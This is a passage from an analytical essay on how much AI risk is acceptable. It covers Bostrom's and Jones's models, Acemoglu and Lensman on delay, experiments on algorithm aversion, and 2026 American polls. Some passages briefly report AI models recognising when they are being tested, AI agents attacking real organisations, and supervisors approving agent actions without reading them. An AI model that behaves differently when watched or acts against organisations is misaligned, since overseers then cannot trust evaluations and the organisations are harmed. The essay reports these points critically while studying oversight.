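Nick Bostrom accepts far higher risks than Jones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence, AI whose general abilities far surpass those of people, to risky surgery for an illness that will eventually kill the patient if untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

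He estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, their yearly risk of death would stay at about 0.07 per cent, and they could expect to live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years. Suppose that launching it kills everyone with probability x. It raises life expectancy if

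(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If success meant only 60 years of life instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Bostrom's result differs from Jones's mostly because Bostrom assumes AI would multiply the length of life by 35, while Jones assumes it would double it.

The threshold of 97 per cent also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom considers other views and observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. If people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, then under his formulas life without superintelligence is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years, and life after a successful launch is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6 years. The threshold then falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

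Bostrom notes that the 97 per cent threshold applies only to people alive now, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work. He reaches it by comparing launching immediately with never launching, though people could also wait. Because the threshold is for the risk of extinction, and a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, the acceptable risk of building one could be even higher. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

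### A short pause at the end

If safety research reduces the risk over time, people have to decide when to launch. Let p be the chance of catastrophe at launch and r the rate at which research reduces it. Before launch, a person's yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40, and after a successful launch it is m₁ = 1/1,400. Bostrom's formula for the best moment can be rearranged as

r·p = m₀(1 − p) − m₁

People should delay a launch as long as another year of research would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance that someone dies during that year whom a launch would have saved. The comparison also includes a small correction for the year of life people enjoy while they wait.

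Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. The formula gives these results without discounting.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

When progress is very slow, waiting isn't worth it, because the first year of delay reduces the risk by only half a percentage point, while more than 1 per cent of people die who might have been saved. When progress is fast, the work is soon done. The best delay is therefore longest when progress is at an intermediate speed. But the result in the first row depends heavily on the discount rate. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the best delay in that row is about 29 years instead of none.

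Bostrom thinks safety research will speed up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them, but will slow down later as they run out of easy improvements. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready, halves during the first year, and then falls by only 5 per cent of its remaining value each year. Waiting is worthwhile throughout the first year. Another year would reduce the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, but the ordinary deaths during that year would be as bad as a rise in risk of about 2.2 points, so the best pause lasts exactly one year.

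Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, people should even speed up development to reach the productive late stage sooner. In another version of the model, where safety tests give imperfect information about the risk, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This policy works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

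Bostrom's predicted burst of safety progress is a guess, and recent experience gives it little support. After OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the replacement it released did only about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. This was one short delay with a system far weaker than superintelligence, so it can't refute Bostrom. But if more capable systems recognise tests more often, researchers may learn less during the stage when he expects the fastest progress.

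A late pause is also hard to arrange. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer pause by using up its lead over rivals, since this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months. Government bans could last longer, but he fears they might drive development into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

### Waiting when harm cannot be undone

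The delay Bostrom describes is useful because researchers make the system safer in the meantime. Delay can also be useful when the system stays the same and people only learn more about it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) studied a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may also cause harm, with risks that society discovers over time. According to Jones's summary, they found that delay can be best when the harm is irreversible.

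Suppose a technology has a one-in-ten chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it brings gains of 10 a year for 20 years. If it is harmful, it does 1,000 in permanent damage. A year of study would reveal whether it is safe.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80 |
| Study for a year, then adopt only if safe | 0.9 × 190 = 171 |
| Adopt now, if harm can be stopped after a loss of 50 | 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 50 = 175 |

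Adopting now is better than never adopting, but if the harm is permanent, waiting is worth more than twice as much as adopting now. If people can reverse the harm cheaply, waiting is slightly worse than adopting now. A technology can therefore pass a go-or-never comparison like Bostrom's even when people should wait to launch it.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society does best to adopt such a technology gradually, usually at an increasing pace. According to the published abstract of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly when the damage is large and proportional to its productivity. Similarly, in the example, doubling both the gains and the damage raises the advantage of waiting over immediate adoption from 91 to 182. These results count against the last clause of the argument for trust, that people have more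 reason to trust a system the further it exceeds them.

Firms may adopt the technology too fast because they don't pay for all the harm they cause. A rule that treats every sector alike helps in the model but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively suggest a tax on machine learning along with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

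The main objection to delay is that people may learn little about a technology they aren't using. In the example, a year's delay that reveals nothing lowers the expected value from 80 to 71. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit the damage. If a tenth of the economy tried the technology for a year and the damage stayed in proportion, the expected value would be 0.9 × (1 + 190) − 0.1 × 100, or about 162, which is nearly as good as learning everything by study alone.

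This makes small trials attractive for a program that reads scans or sets prices. They help less with a system that could copy itself or attack other networks, because even a small trial might do large damage. Delay also has drawbacks. Gans (2024) describes Acemoglu and Lensman's result as a precautionary motive for delay, and cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of legal liability.

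### What people would have without AI

The case for accepting a risk is strongest when the alternative is bad. In Jones's first model, the economy does not grow without AI. Bostrom mentions that Tom Houlden has extended this model to include both growth without AI and pauses that improve safety.

The effect of the first change can be roughly calculated. If the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, AI adds 8 percentage points, not 10, so people should stop using it when a year of life is worth 8 years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, this cuts the time they use AI from 40 years to 20 and the chance of extinction from 33 to 18 per cent. The true reduction would be larger, because survivors would keep getting richer after they stopped, which gives them more to lose.

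In Jones's second model, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year without AI, but medicine does not improve. If ordinary medicine instead lowered yearly mortality from 1 to 0.75 per cent, half the improvement Jones attributes to AI, welfare without AI would rise from 325 to 373, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 29 to about 18 per cent.

Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait for superintelligence, and that it might come from less general AI. He thinks this is more likely if superintelligence is still decades away. This matters a great deal to his argument because people who can get most of the extra years from a specialised medical system have much less reason to risk their lives on a general one. Similarly, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) prove in their *Online Appendix* that the threshold for acceptable damage is lower when the old technology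 improves faster.

### Future generations

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom concentrates on people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work on the long-term future helped persuade others to care about later generations. Extinction would end our lives and prevent those of everyone who might have lived after us.

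The 97 per cent threshold for acceptable risk can fall a lot if people personally care whether humanity survives. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as k more years of their own life, and humanity is sure to survive if nobody launches superintelligence. The threshold becomes 1 − (40 + k)/(1,400 + k), which is 94 per cent when k is 40, 49 per cent when k is 1,400, and 12 per cent when k is 10,000. If success brings only 60 years of life, even a k of 40 reduces the threshold from 33 to 20 per cent.

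Jones found that greater concern for the future doesn't always favour caution. In a scenario where AI brings infinite consumption and risk aversion is 2, Jones reduced the discount rate so that later generations counted for more. The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI left mortality unchanged, but rose from 30 to 91 per cent if AI also halved mortality, because every later generation would live longer too.

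But this second result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could launch a safer system in 50 years, most future generations would still get the longer lives, and the delay would mainly harm the people who died in the meantime. Giving more weight to the future is then a reason to wait, as long as waiting makes the launch safer and nothing else destroys humanity first. Bostrom insists on that last condition because he expects other new technologies to make the world more dangerous.

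Jones also points out that his models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but many people would consider extinction much worse, because the survivors of the second disaster could eventually restore the population. In Jones's model, the population grows at a fixed rate, so it stays 10 per cent smaller than it would have been. If people give extra weight to extinction for this reason, the acceptable risks will be lower than those he calculates.

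### Unequal stakes and consent

A launch exposes everyone to the same catastrophe, but some people have more to gain or lose than others. If a successful launch added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 8 years left who wanted to maximise their life expectancy should accept a risk of up to 1 − 8/28, or 71 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should accept only 25 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor tend to have less to lose and more to gain.

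Jones finds a similar conflict between richer and poorer people. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, while someone who consumes half the average values it at 2.5 years of theirs. If AI brings 10 per cent growth with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the richer person should reject it and the poorer one should want it.

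Both arguments assume that the benefits reach the people who are supposed to want them. If a successful launch gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and left everyone else with 40, average life expectancy would be 176 years. Bostrom's formula would still allow a risk of 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom also writes that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the threshold would permit a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people, because the other 3 per cent would live 1,400 years each, which raises the average across everyone from 40 years to 42.

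Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but a developer who launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent, but not everyone, since he says requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. If others delay AI, people may die of curable diseases without having consented to the delay. That is a good reason to count the harm from waiting, but it doesn't give a company the right to choose for everyone.

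Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes. He guesses that most people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe. Bostrom gives reasons why people's answers to researchers might not settle the matter. For example, people may misjudge the risks or benefits, or care about others as well as themselves. Bostrom expects concern for children and concern for parents to roughly cancel out, but Häggström points out that this leaves out people not yet born.

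He also accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for haste while holding a more modest claim in reserve. The charge seems only partly fair. Bostrom says in the subtitle and the abstract that he is considering only existing people, and he says more than once that other considerations matter. But he presents the comparison with surgery as the right way to think about superintelligence in general, and it fits only if we ignore future generations.

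### Risk figures nobody has measured

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, it is optimal to run AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 per cent but to stop at once if it is 2 per cent, so any policy based on the first model depends on a guess about δ. The second model gives a threshold for acceptable risk instead, but using it still requires an estimate of the actual risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With a risk aversion of 2, both estimates are too high if AI only raises growth and acceptable if it also halves mortality.

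Even a good estimate of the overall risk can mislead because, as Jones notes, AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the same scenarios in which it could improve life the most. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI becomes powerful enough to double life expectancy, and a 50 per cent chance that AI that powerful would kill everyone. Their estimate of the overall risk is 10 per cent, but the threshold of 29 per cent applies to AI that doubles life expectancy, so they should compare it with their 50 per cent estimate.

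## What experiments show about how people judge capable machines

The economic models weigh the chance of death against the extra years or income that people gain. Whether people chose a risk and whether it frightens them make no difference in these models, but people care about both when they judge real technologies. Psychologists first studied this with hazards such as nuclear power, and later with forecasting programs and robots that do better than people.

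### Risks people choose and risks they dread

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from accident records how much risk society accepts in return for a benefit. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. He also concluded that the acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk.

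Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. Risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for chosen activities and to roughly the sixth power for imposed ones. Doubling the benefit therefore multiplies the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for chosen activities and 64 for imposed ones, so there is no fixed ratio between the two risks. Starr's curve for imposed risks had only four data points, and he had not assigned any benefit to one of them, natural hazards. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, whereas another reasonable method gives about $100.

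The factor of 1,000 is therefore unreliable. Otway and Cohen did agree that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk seem to matter a lot to whether people accept it. They also pointed out that accident records show how large a risk was, but not how large people thought it was.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described two factors that explain much of how people rate hazards. One is dread, which is high for risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfairly shared. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for risks that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more they wanted strict regulation. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths per year much more closely. When researchers repeated an early survey of this kind almost 40 years later, they found nearly the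 same ranking of hazards, and dread had become more important.

Dread can be reasonable when people may be unable to correct a mistake in time, a danger that the expected number of deaths leaves out. Suppose one factory kills ten people every year, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year. But people can close the first factory after a year, having lost ten lives, while the second may give no warning before it kills 100,000.

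### When a benefit makes a risk look smaller

People tend to see less risk in a technology when they see more benefit in it. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked a technology judged its benefits as high and its risks as low, while people who disliked it did the reverse. Yet useful technologies are often dangerous, and people would probably ban a technology that was both dangerous and useless.

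Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both a technology's risks and its benefits from their general feeling about it. In their first experiment, 54 students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as pesticides and bicycles. Half of the students had only about five seconds for each rating. For the average item, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. This fits the theory, since people with little time to think would rely more on feeling, but the groups were small.

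In a second experiment, just over 200 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated both risks and benefits again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record but did not mention its benefits. Among students who read it, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

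Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. The text changed the rating it was meant to change in only half of the cases. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted 45 per cent of the time, stayed the same 31 per cent and moved the opposite way 23 per cent.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same pattern except when people read that a technology had few benefits.

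| What people read | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

The last row may reflect people's understanding that useless technologies are rarely dangerous. Efendic and colleagues also caution that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the link. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

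Whatever the cause, the link could mislead people about AI. Someone who reads that an AI system has found a new drug may think the system is safer, although the drug is evidence only of what the system can do. The mistake is worse for AI than for food preservatives, because the same general ability can increase both the benefits and the possible harm.

### People who abandon a better forecaster

In most of these studies, people rated technologies from a name or short description. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed people a machine's results and then gave them a financial reason to choose the better forecaster. In the first experiment, 361 participants used data on business school applicants to predict how well each had done at the school. A statistical model made the same predictions. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts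 or the model's.

About two-thirds of participants who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. The second group had watched the model make mistakes, but in the experiments with business students, people's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's. Many participants turned down the model even after seeing both its results and the human ones. In a later experiment, people who had seen the model err also preferred another person's forecasts to the model's, so pride in one's own judgement doesn't fully explain the effect.

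Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. This can be rational, because people often know less about a machine's reliability than a person's. Suppose a new machine has a 90 per cent chance of being sound and failing 1 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent chance of being faulty and failing 20 per cent of the time. Its expected failure rate is 2.9 per cent. If it fails on its first case, the chance that it is faulty rises to 69 per cent and its expected failure rate to about 14 per cent. A single mistake would not change the expected failure rate of a colleague already known to fail 5 per cent of the time.

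However, a long enough record of success should restore confidence. If the same machine then succeeds 19 times in a row, the chance that it is faulty falls to about 4 per cent. Participants who had seen both the model's results and their own could compare the two fairly, and those who still chose themselves were probably making a mistake that worsened their results.

### People who prefer a machine's advice

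Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph. The participants then received a piece of advice and could revise their estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured its influence by the weight on advice:

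weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 70 kilograms, is then advised that the answer is 80 and settles on 75 has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent. On average, people gave advice from the algorithm a weight of about 45 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for advice from other people, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Logg and colleagues found a similar preference for the algorithm when people predicted how popular songs would be and whether two strangers would be attracted to each other.

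These results fit those of Dietvorst and colleagues better than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in the experiment with business students, most people who had not seen the model's mistakes also chose it. People's choices also depended on the alternative. Nearly nine in ten of Logg's participants chose the algorithm over another person, but only about two-thirds chose it over their own estimate.

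Giving an algorithm's estimate a weight of 45 per cent can still be too little. If a person's errors are independent of the algorithm's and typically twice as large, the best weight on the algorithm's estimate is 2²/(2² + 1²), or 80 per cent. People can therefore prefer a machine to other advisers and still rely on it too little. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

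People's trust in algorithms also depends on the task. For *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann ran four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two online field studies with more than 56,000. People trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than with tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. When the researchers described a task as more objective, people became more willing to use an algorithm for it.

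In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues combined the results of 163 studies. They found that people tend to prefer AI when they think that it is more capable than a person and that the task doesn't require attention to someone's individual circumstances. If either condition is missing, people tend to prefer a person. By this account, people turn against a machine after seeing it make mistakes because they stop believing it is more capable.

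Greater ability is thus a common reason for accepting a machine, but people act on the ability they perceive, and they can overestimate what chatbots know. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, an effect that cannot arise with a forecasting model that gives only a number.

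Feedback probably also explains part of the difference. In the business school experiment, participants learned what had happened to the students, so they saw every mistake. People usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a fluent mistake. Most tasks beyond human ability resemble the chatbot case, which suggests that people could trust a machine too much on the tasks where they can't see its errors.

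### Machines that outperform people

Unlike these experiments, *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat and Support for Robotics Research* (2016), by Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues, tested whether superiority itself makes a machine seem threatening. Participants watched a video of either an android (a robot that looks very much like a person) or a humanoid robot (one that has a human shape but is obviously a machine). Some also heard that new robots could outperform people at various physical and mental tasks.

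Among people who heard this claim of superiority, the android seemed more threatening than the humanoid, and those who saw it supported robotics research less. Without the claim, the two robots seemed about equally threatening. The claim mattered most when the machine also looked human, so the result doesn't show that people fear every machine that outperforms them.

The researchers measured realistic threats, which are threats to people's jobs, safety or resources, and identity threats, which are threats to the sense that humans are special. Only realistic threats bear on whether people have reason to fear a machine. A program that writes better poetry than any human may hurt a poet's self-esteem, but that doesn't make it more likely to harm anyone.

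Jakub Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck varied autonomy instead in *Can We Control It?* (2017). Participants who watched a video of supposedly autonomous robots saw robots as a greater threat of both kinds than participants who watched robots that supposedly depended on human commands. They also held more negative attitudes towards robots and opposed robotics research more strongly. Because the study varied whether humans appeared to be in control, it comes closer than the android experiment to the concern behind the argument for fear. The result also fits Slovic's finding that people dread what they think nobody can control.

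Both studies measured people's ratings after a short video of robots whose abilities the researchers had only claimed. They show that such claims can change attitudes, at least for a few minutes. They can't show how someone would feel about a capable system after using it at work for a year, and neither study made participants give up anything to avoid the robots.

### Mapping the risks and benefits of AI

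Philipp Brauner and colleagues, mostly at RWTH Aachen University, surveyed 1,100 people in Germany for *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The survey used 71 short statements about what AI might do in future, in areas from medicine and driving to art and war. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it would be overall. They thought many of the developments were likely, but often saw high risks, limited benefits and low overall value in them.

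Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4 per cent of the variation in overall value across the statements. The standardised weights were −0.50 for risk and +0.71 for benefit, so a statement rated one standard deviation higher than another on both would have a predicted value 0.21 standard deviations higher. Perceived likelihood was not significantly related to value.

The ratings are consistent with people judging AI by adding up gains and losses, with somewhat more weight on the gains, but they don't establish it. Each participant gave all the ratings, so a general liking or dislike of a development could have influenced every one of them. Finucane's experiments suggest that this happens. In that case, people might start with the overall judgement and fit the risks and benefits to it.

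Averages also hide how much individuals differ. In Finucane and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings without time pressure was −0.75 across the items' average ratings, but only −0.33 on average within a single person's ratings. Similarly, the 96.4 per cent figure describes how people in general rank the 71 developments and can't be used to predict what any one person thinks of them.

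In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner and colleagues compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts thought AI developments were more likely, less risky and more useful. Both groups gave benefits more weight than risks, and the experts did so more strongly. Experts may see less risk because they know more. But they have also chosen to work on AI, so they are more likely to have liked it from the start, and the inverse link between perceived benefit and perceived risk may affect them too.

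Brauner and colleagues also gave the 71 statements to 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. The Chinese group was more optimistic about AI's benefits to society but gave risk and benefit almost equal weight, while the German group gave benefit about twice the weight of risk. Samples this small support few conclusions about either country, but the results show that people can be hopeful about a technology without ignoring its risks.

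### Is wanting control a bias?

People may refuse to rely on a machine because they want to keep some control over the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested how much control people need before they will use an algorithm. In three studies, participants predicted outcomes such as test scores for money. They could use their own forecasts or those of an expert-built algorithm that they knew was imperfect.

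In the first study, about a third of participants chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Roughly three-quarters chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale, or could change only some of the forecasts. In the second study, about half chose the algorithm when they could not change its forecasts, and about 70 per cent chose it when they could. Whether the limit was 2, 5 or 10 points made little difference.

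People who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts earned more, because more of them used the algorithm. They can earn more even if their adjustments make its forecasts worse. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 23 points on average, the algorithm's by 17 and the adjusted forecasts by 18. If a third of people use the algorithm when they can't adjust it, and the rest use their own forecasts, the average error is 21 points. If three-quarters use it when they can adjust it, the average error is about 19.

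Refusing the algorithm in such a task looks like a bias, since participants had good evidence that it was better and a bad forecast could cost them only part of a small bonus. But the same preference for control may be sensible when the stakes are higher, because a supervisor who makes the average decision slightly worse can still reduce expected harm by preventing a rare disaster.

The forecasting experiments leave out such disasters. Their participants could also learn from the outcomes whether the algorithm was better, which may be impossible when a task is beyond human ability. If nobody can establish that a machine's results are right, its superiority is uncertain, and wanting to be able to stop it is a sound response. These experiments are good evidence that people underuse some machines that have proved better at small, repeated tasks, but not that people are too cautious about systems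 whose failures could be large and hard to detect.

People may still ask for too little control to correct large errors. About as many participants chose to use the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 points as when they could adjust them by 10, although a 2-point adjustment can't correct a forecast that is wrong by 40. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control, but not necessarily more of it. In their third study, participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more likely than those who couldn't to believe that the algorithm forecast better than they did, although it was the same algorithm for both groups.

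A company could therefore get people to rely on its system by adding a setting or an approval button that does nothing to prevent a serious failure. Supervisors who approve an agent's actions without reading them have this sort of control.

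## What the public, experts and developers choose when asked

In the forecasting experiments, people could see how often a machine had been right. Nobody can give the public such a record for advanced AI as a whole, so people answering polls about it must judge without one. Their answers show what they want, though not how dangerous AI is. What the public wants matters if developers need some form of consent before they expose everyone to a risk.

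### The American polls of autumn 2026

AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly, and about a quarter at about the right pace. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About half said the same about promoting innovation.

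In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent called a slowdown in AI development a good thing and 13 per cent called it a bad thing. The rest were unsure or didn't answer (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

CBS and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States must develop it faster than China, and many of those who wanted to slow its development must have thought so too. The United States could do both if China also slowed down, or if the American lead were large enough to give some of it up.

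ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent good. For them personally, 50 per cent called it good and 49 per cent bad.

Most people already favoured caution before the summer of attacks by AI agents on real organisations that preceded these polls. In February, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 poll for a think tank in which 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. The attacks may have made people surer of their view.

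### How the question moves the answer

Different pollsters get fairly similar answers when they ask about the pace of AI. In January 2026, six in ten voters said AI was moving too fast, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), as did 71 per cent of adults in a May poll cited by YouGov (2026). Answers vary much more when pollsters ask people to weigh AI's gains against its harms.

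| Choice | Favourable to AI | In between | Unfavourable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh costs, or the reverse | 34% | – | 57% |
| Agree or disagree that benefits outweigh risks | 35% | 27% | 37% |
| More good than harm, equal amounts, or more harm | 9% | 52% | 39% |

The first row comes from an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, reported by The Washington Times (2026). The second comes from Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), in which 1,000 adults surveyed on 13–18 May judged the statement "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks." The third comes from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

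Among people who took a side, 63 per cent were negative about AI in NBC's poll, about half in Verasight's and 81 per cent in Gallup's. A newspaper could therefore cite a real poll to report either that Americans are evenly split or that they overwhelmingly see more harm than good.

NBC and Verasight found almost the same share of favourable answers, but Verasight's unfavourable share was 20 points lower. The simplest explanation is that people who would otherwise have answered unfavourably chose the middle option. But Verasight also asked whether people agreed with a statement in AI's favour, and some respondents tend to agree with any statement they are given. NBC asked about costs, which may bring jobs and electricity bills to mind more than "risks" does. The polls were also taken more than two months apart, one of voters and the other of all adults. A pollster would have to give each version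 to a random half of the same sample to separate these causes.

Pollsters also ask people to choose between two goals. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. On a similar question in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent put safe and responsible development first and 23 per cent put staying ahead first. Such answers show which goal people rank higher, but not how much of the other they would give up for it, since someone who would accept a delay of one month gives the same answer as someone who would accept ten years.

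Pew asked about AI's risks and benefits separately, so respondents did not have to weigh one against the other. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 5,023 adults surveyed on 9–15 June 2025. Fifty-seven per cent rated AI's risks for society as high, 25 per cent rated its benefits as high, and 15 per cent rated both as high.

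These figures imply that 60 per cent of Americans who saw high benefits from AI (15 of every 25) also saw high risks, compared with 56 per cent of everyone else (42 of every 75). Leaving out people who were unsure about the risks could raise the second figure to 66 per cent at most. In experiments, people often see less risk in a technology when they see more benefit in it, but that link was weak or absent here.

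### What people name without a prompt

Pew Research Center then asked people to give, in their own words, the main reason for their high or low ratings. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 27 per cent of those who saw high risks named the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18 per cent named the effect on accurate information, and 17 per cent named people's ability to control AI. Since 57 per cent of adults saw high risks, only about 10 per cent of all adults both saw high risks and named control.

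One of them, a man in his sixties, made an argument similar to Wiener's. He wrote that the technology would advance faster than people could anticipate its effects, and that society would be too slow to control it.

Among those who saw high benefits, 23 per cent said that AI would expand human and technological abilities, for example by speeding up science and medicine, while 41 per cent cited efficiency. The 23 per cent amounts to about 6 per cent of all adults. Without prompting, then, few Americans give either of the reasons central to this question: gains that people can't get without AI, and the loss of control over it.

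This is consistent with AP-NORC's finding that eight in ten people consider human control highly important. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, but they can endorse other concerns when they see them on a list. If pollsters asked about the drawbacks of flying, for example, few people would mention engine failure first, but nearly everyone would call engine maintenance very important if asked about it.

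"Control" can also mean different things. In Pew's survey, 61 per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which is mostly about having a choice, whereas the man in his sixties was worried about whether society could keep up. AP-NORC's respondents may have had either in mind. Voters asked to compare two risks were somewhat more worried about AI disrupting the economy than about it escaping human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026).

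Many people who worry about AI don't think it outperforms them. Gallup reports that on every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and medical advice, Americans still tended to rate AI as worse than people. The share rating it equal grew between the surveys, but the share rating it better barely rose. So the worry can't rest mainly on AI having surpassed people at such tasks.

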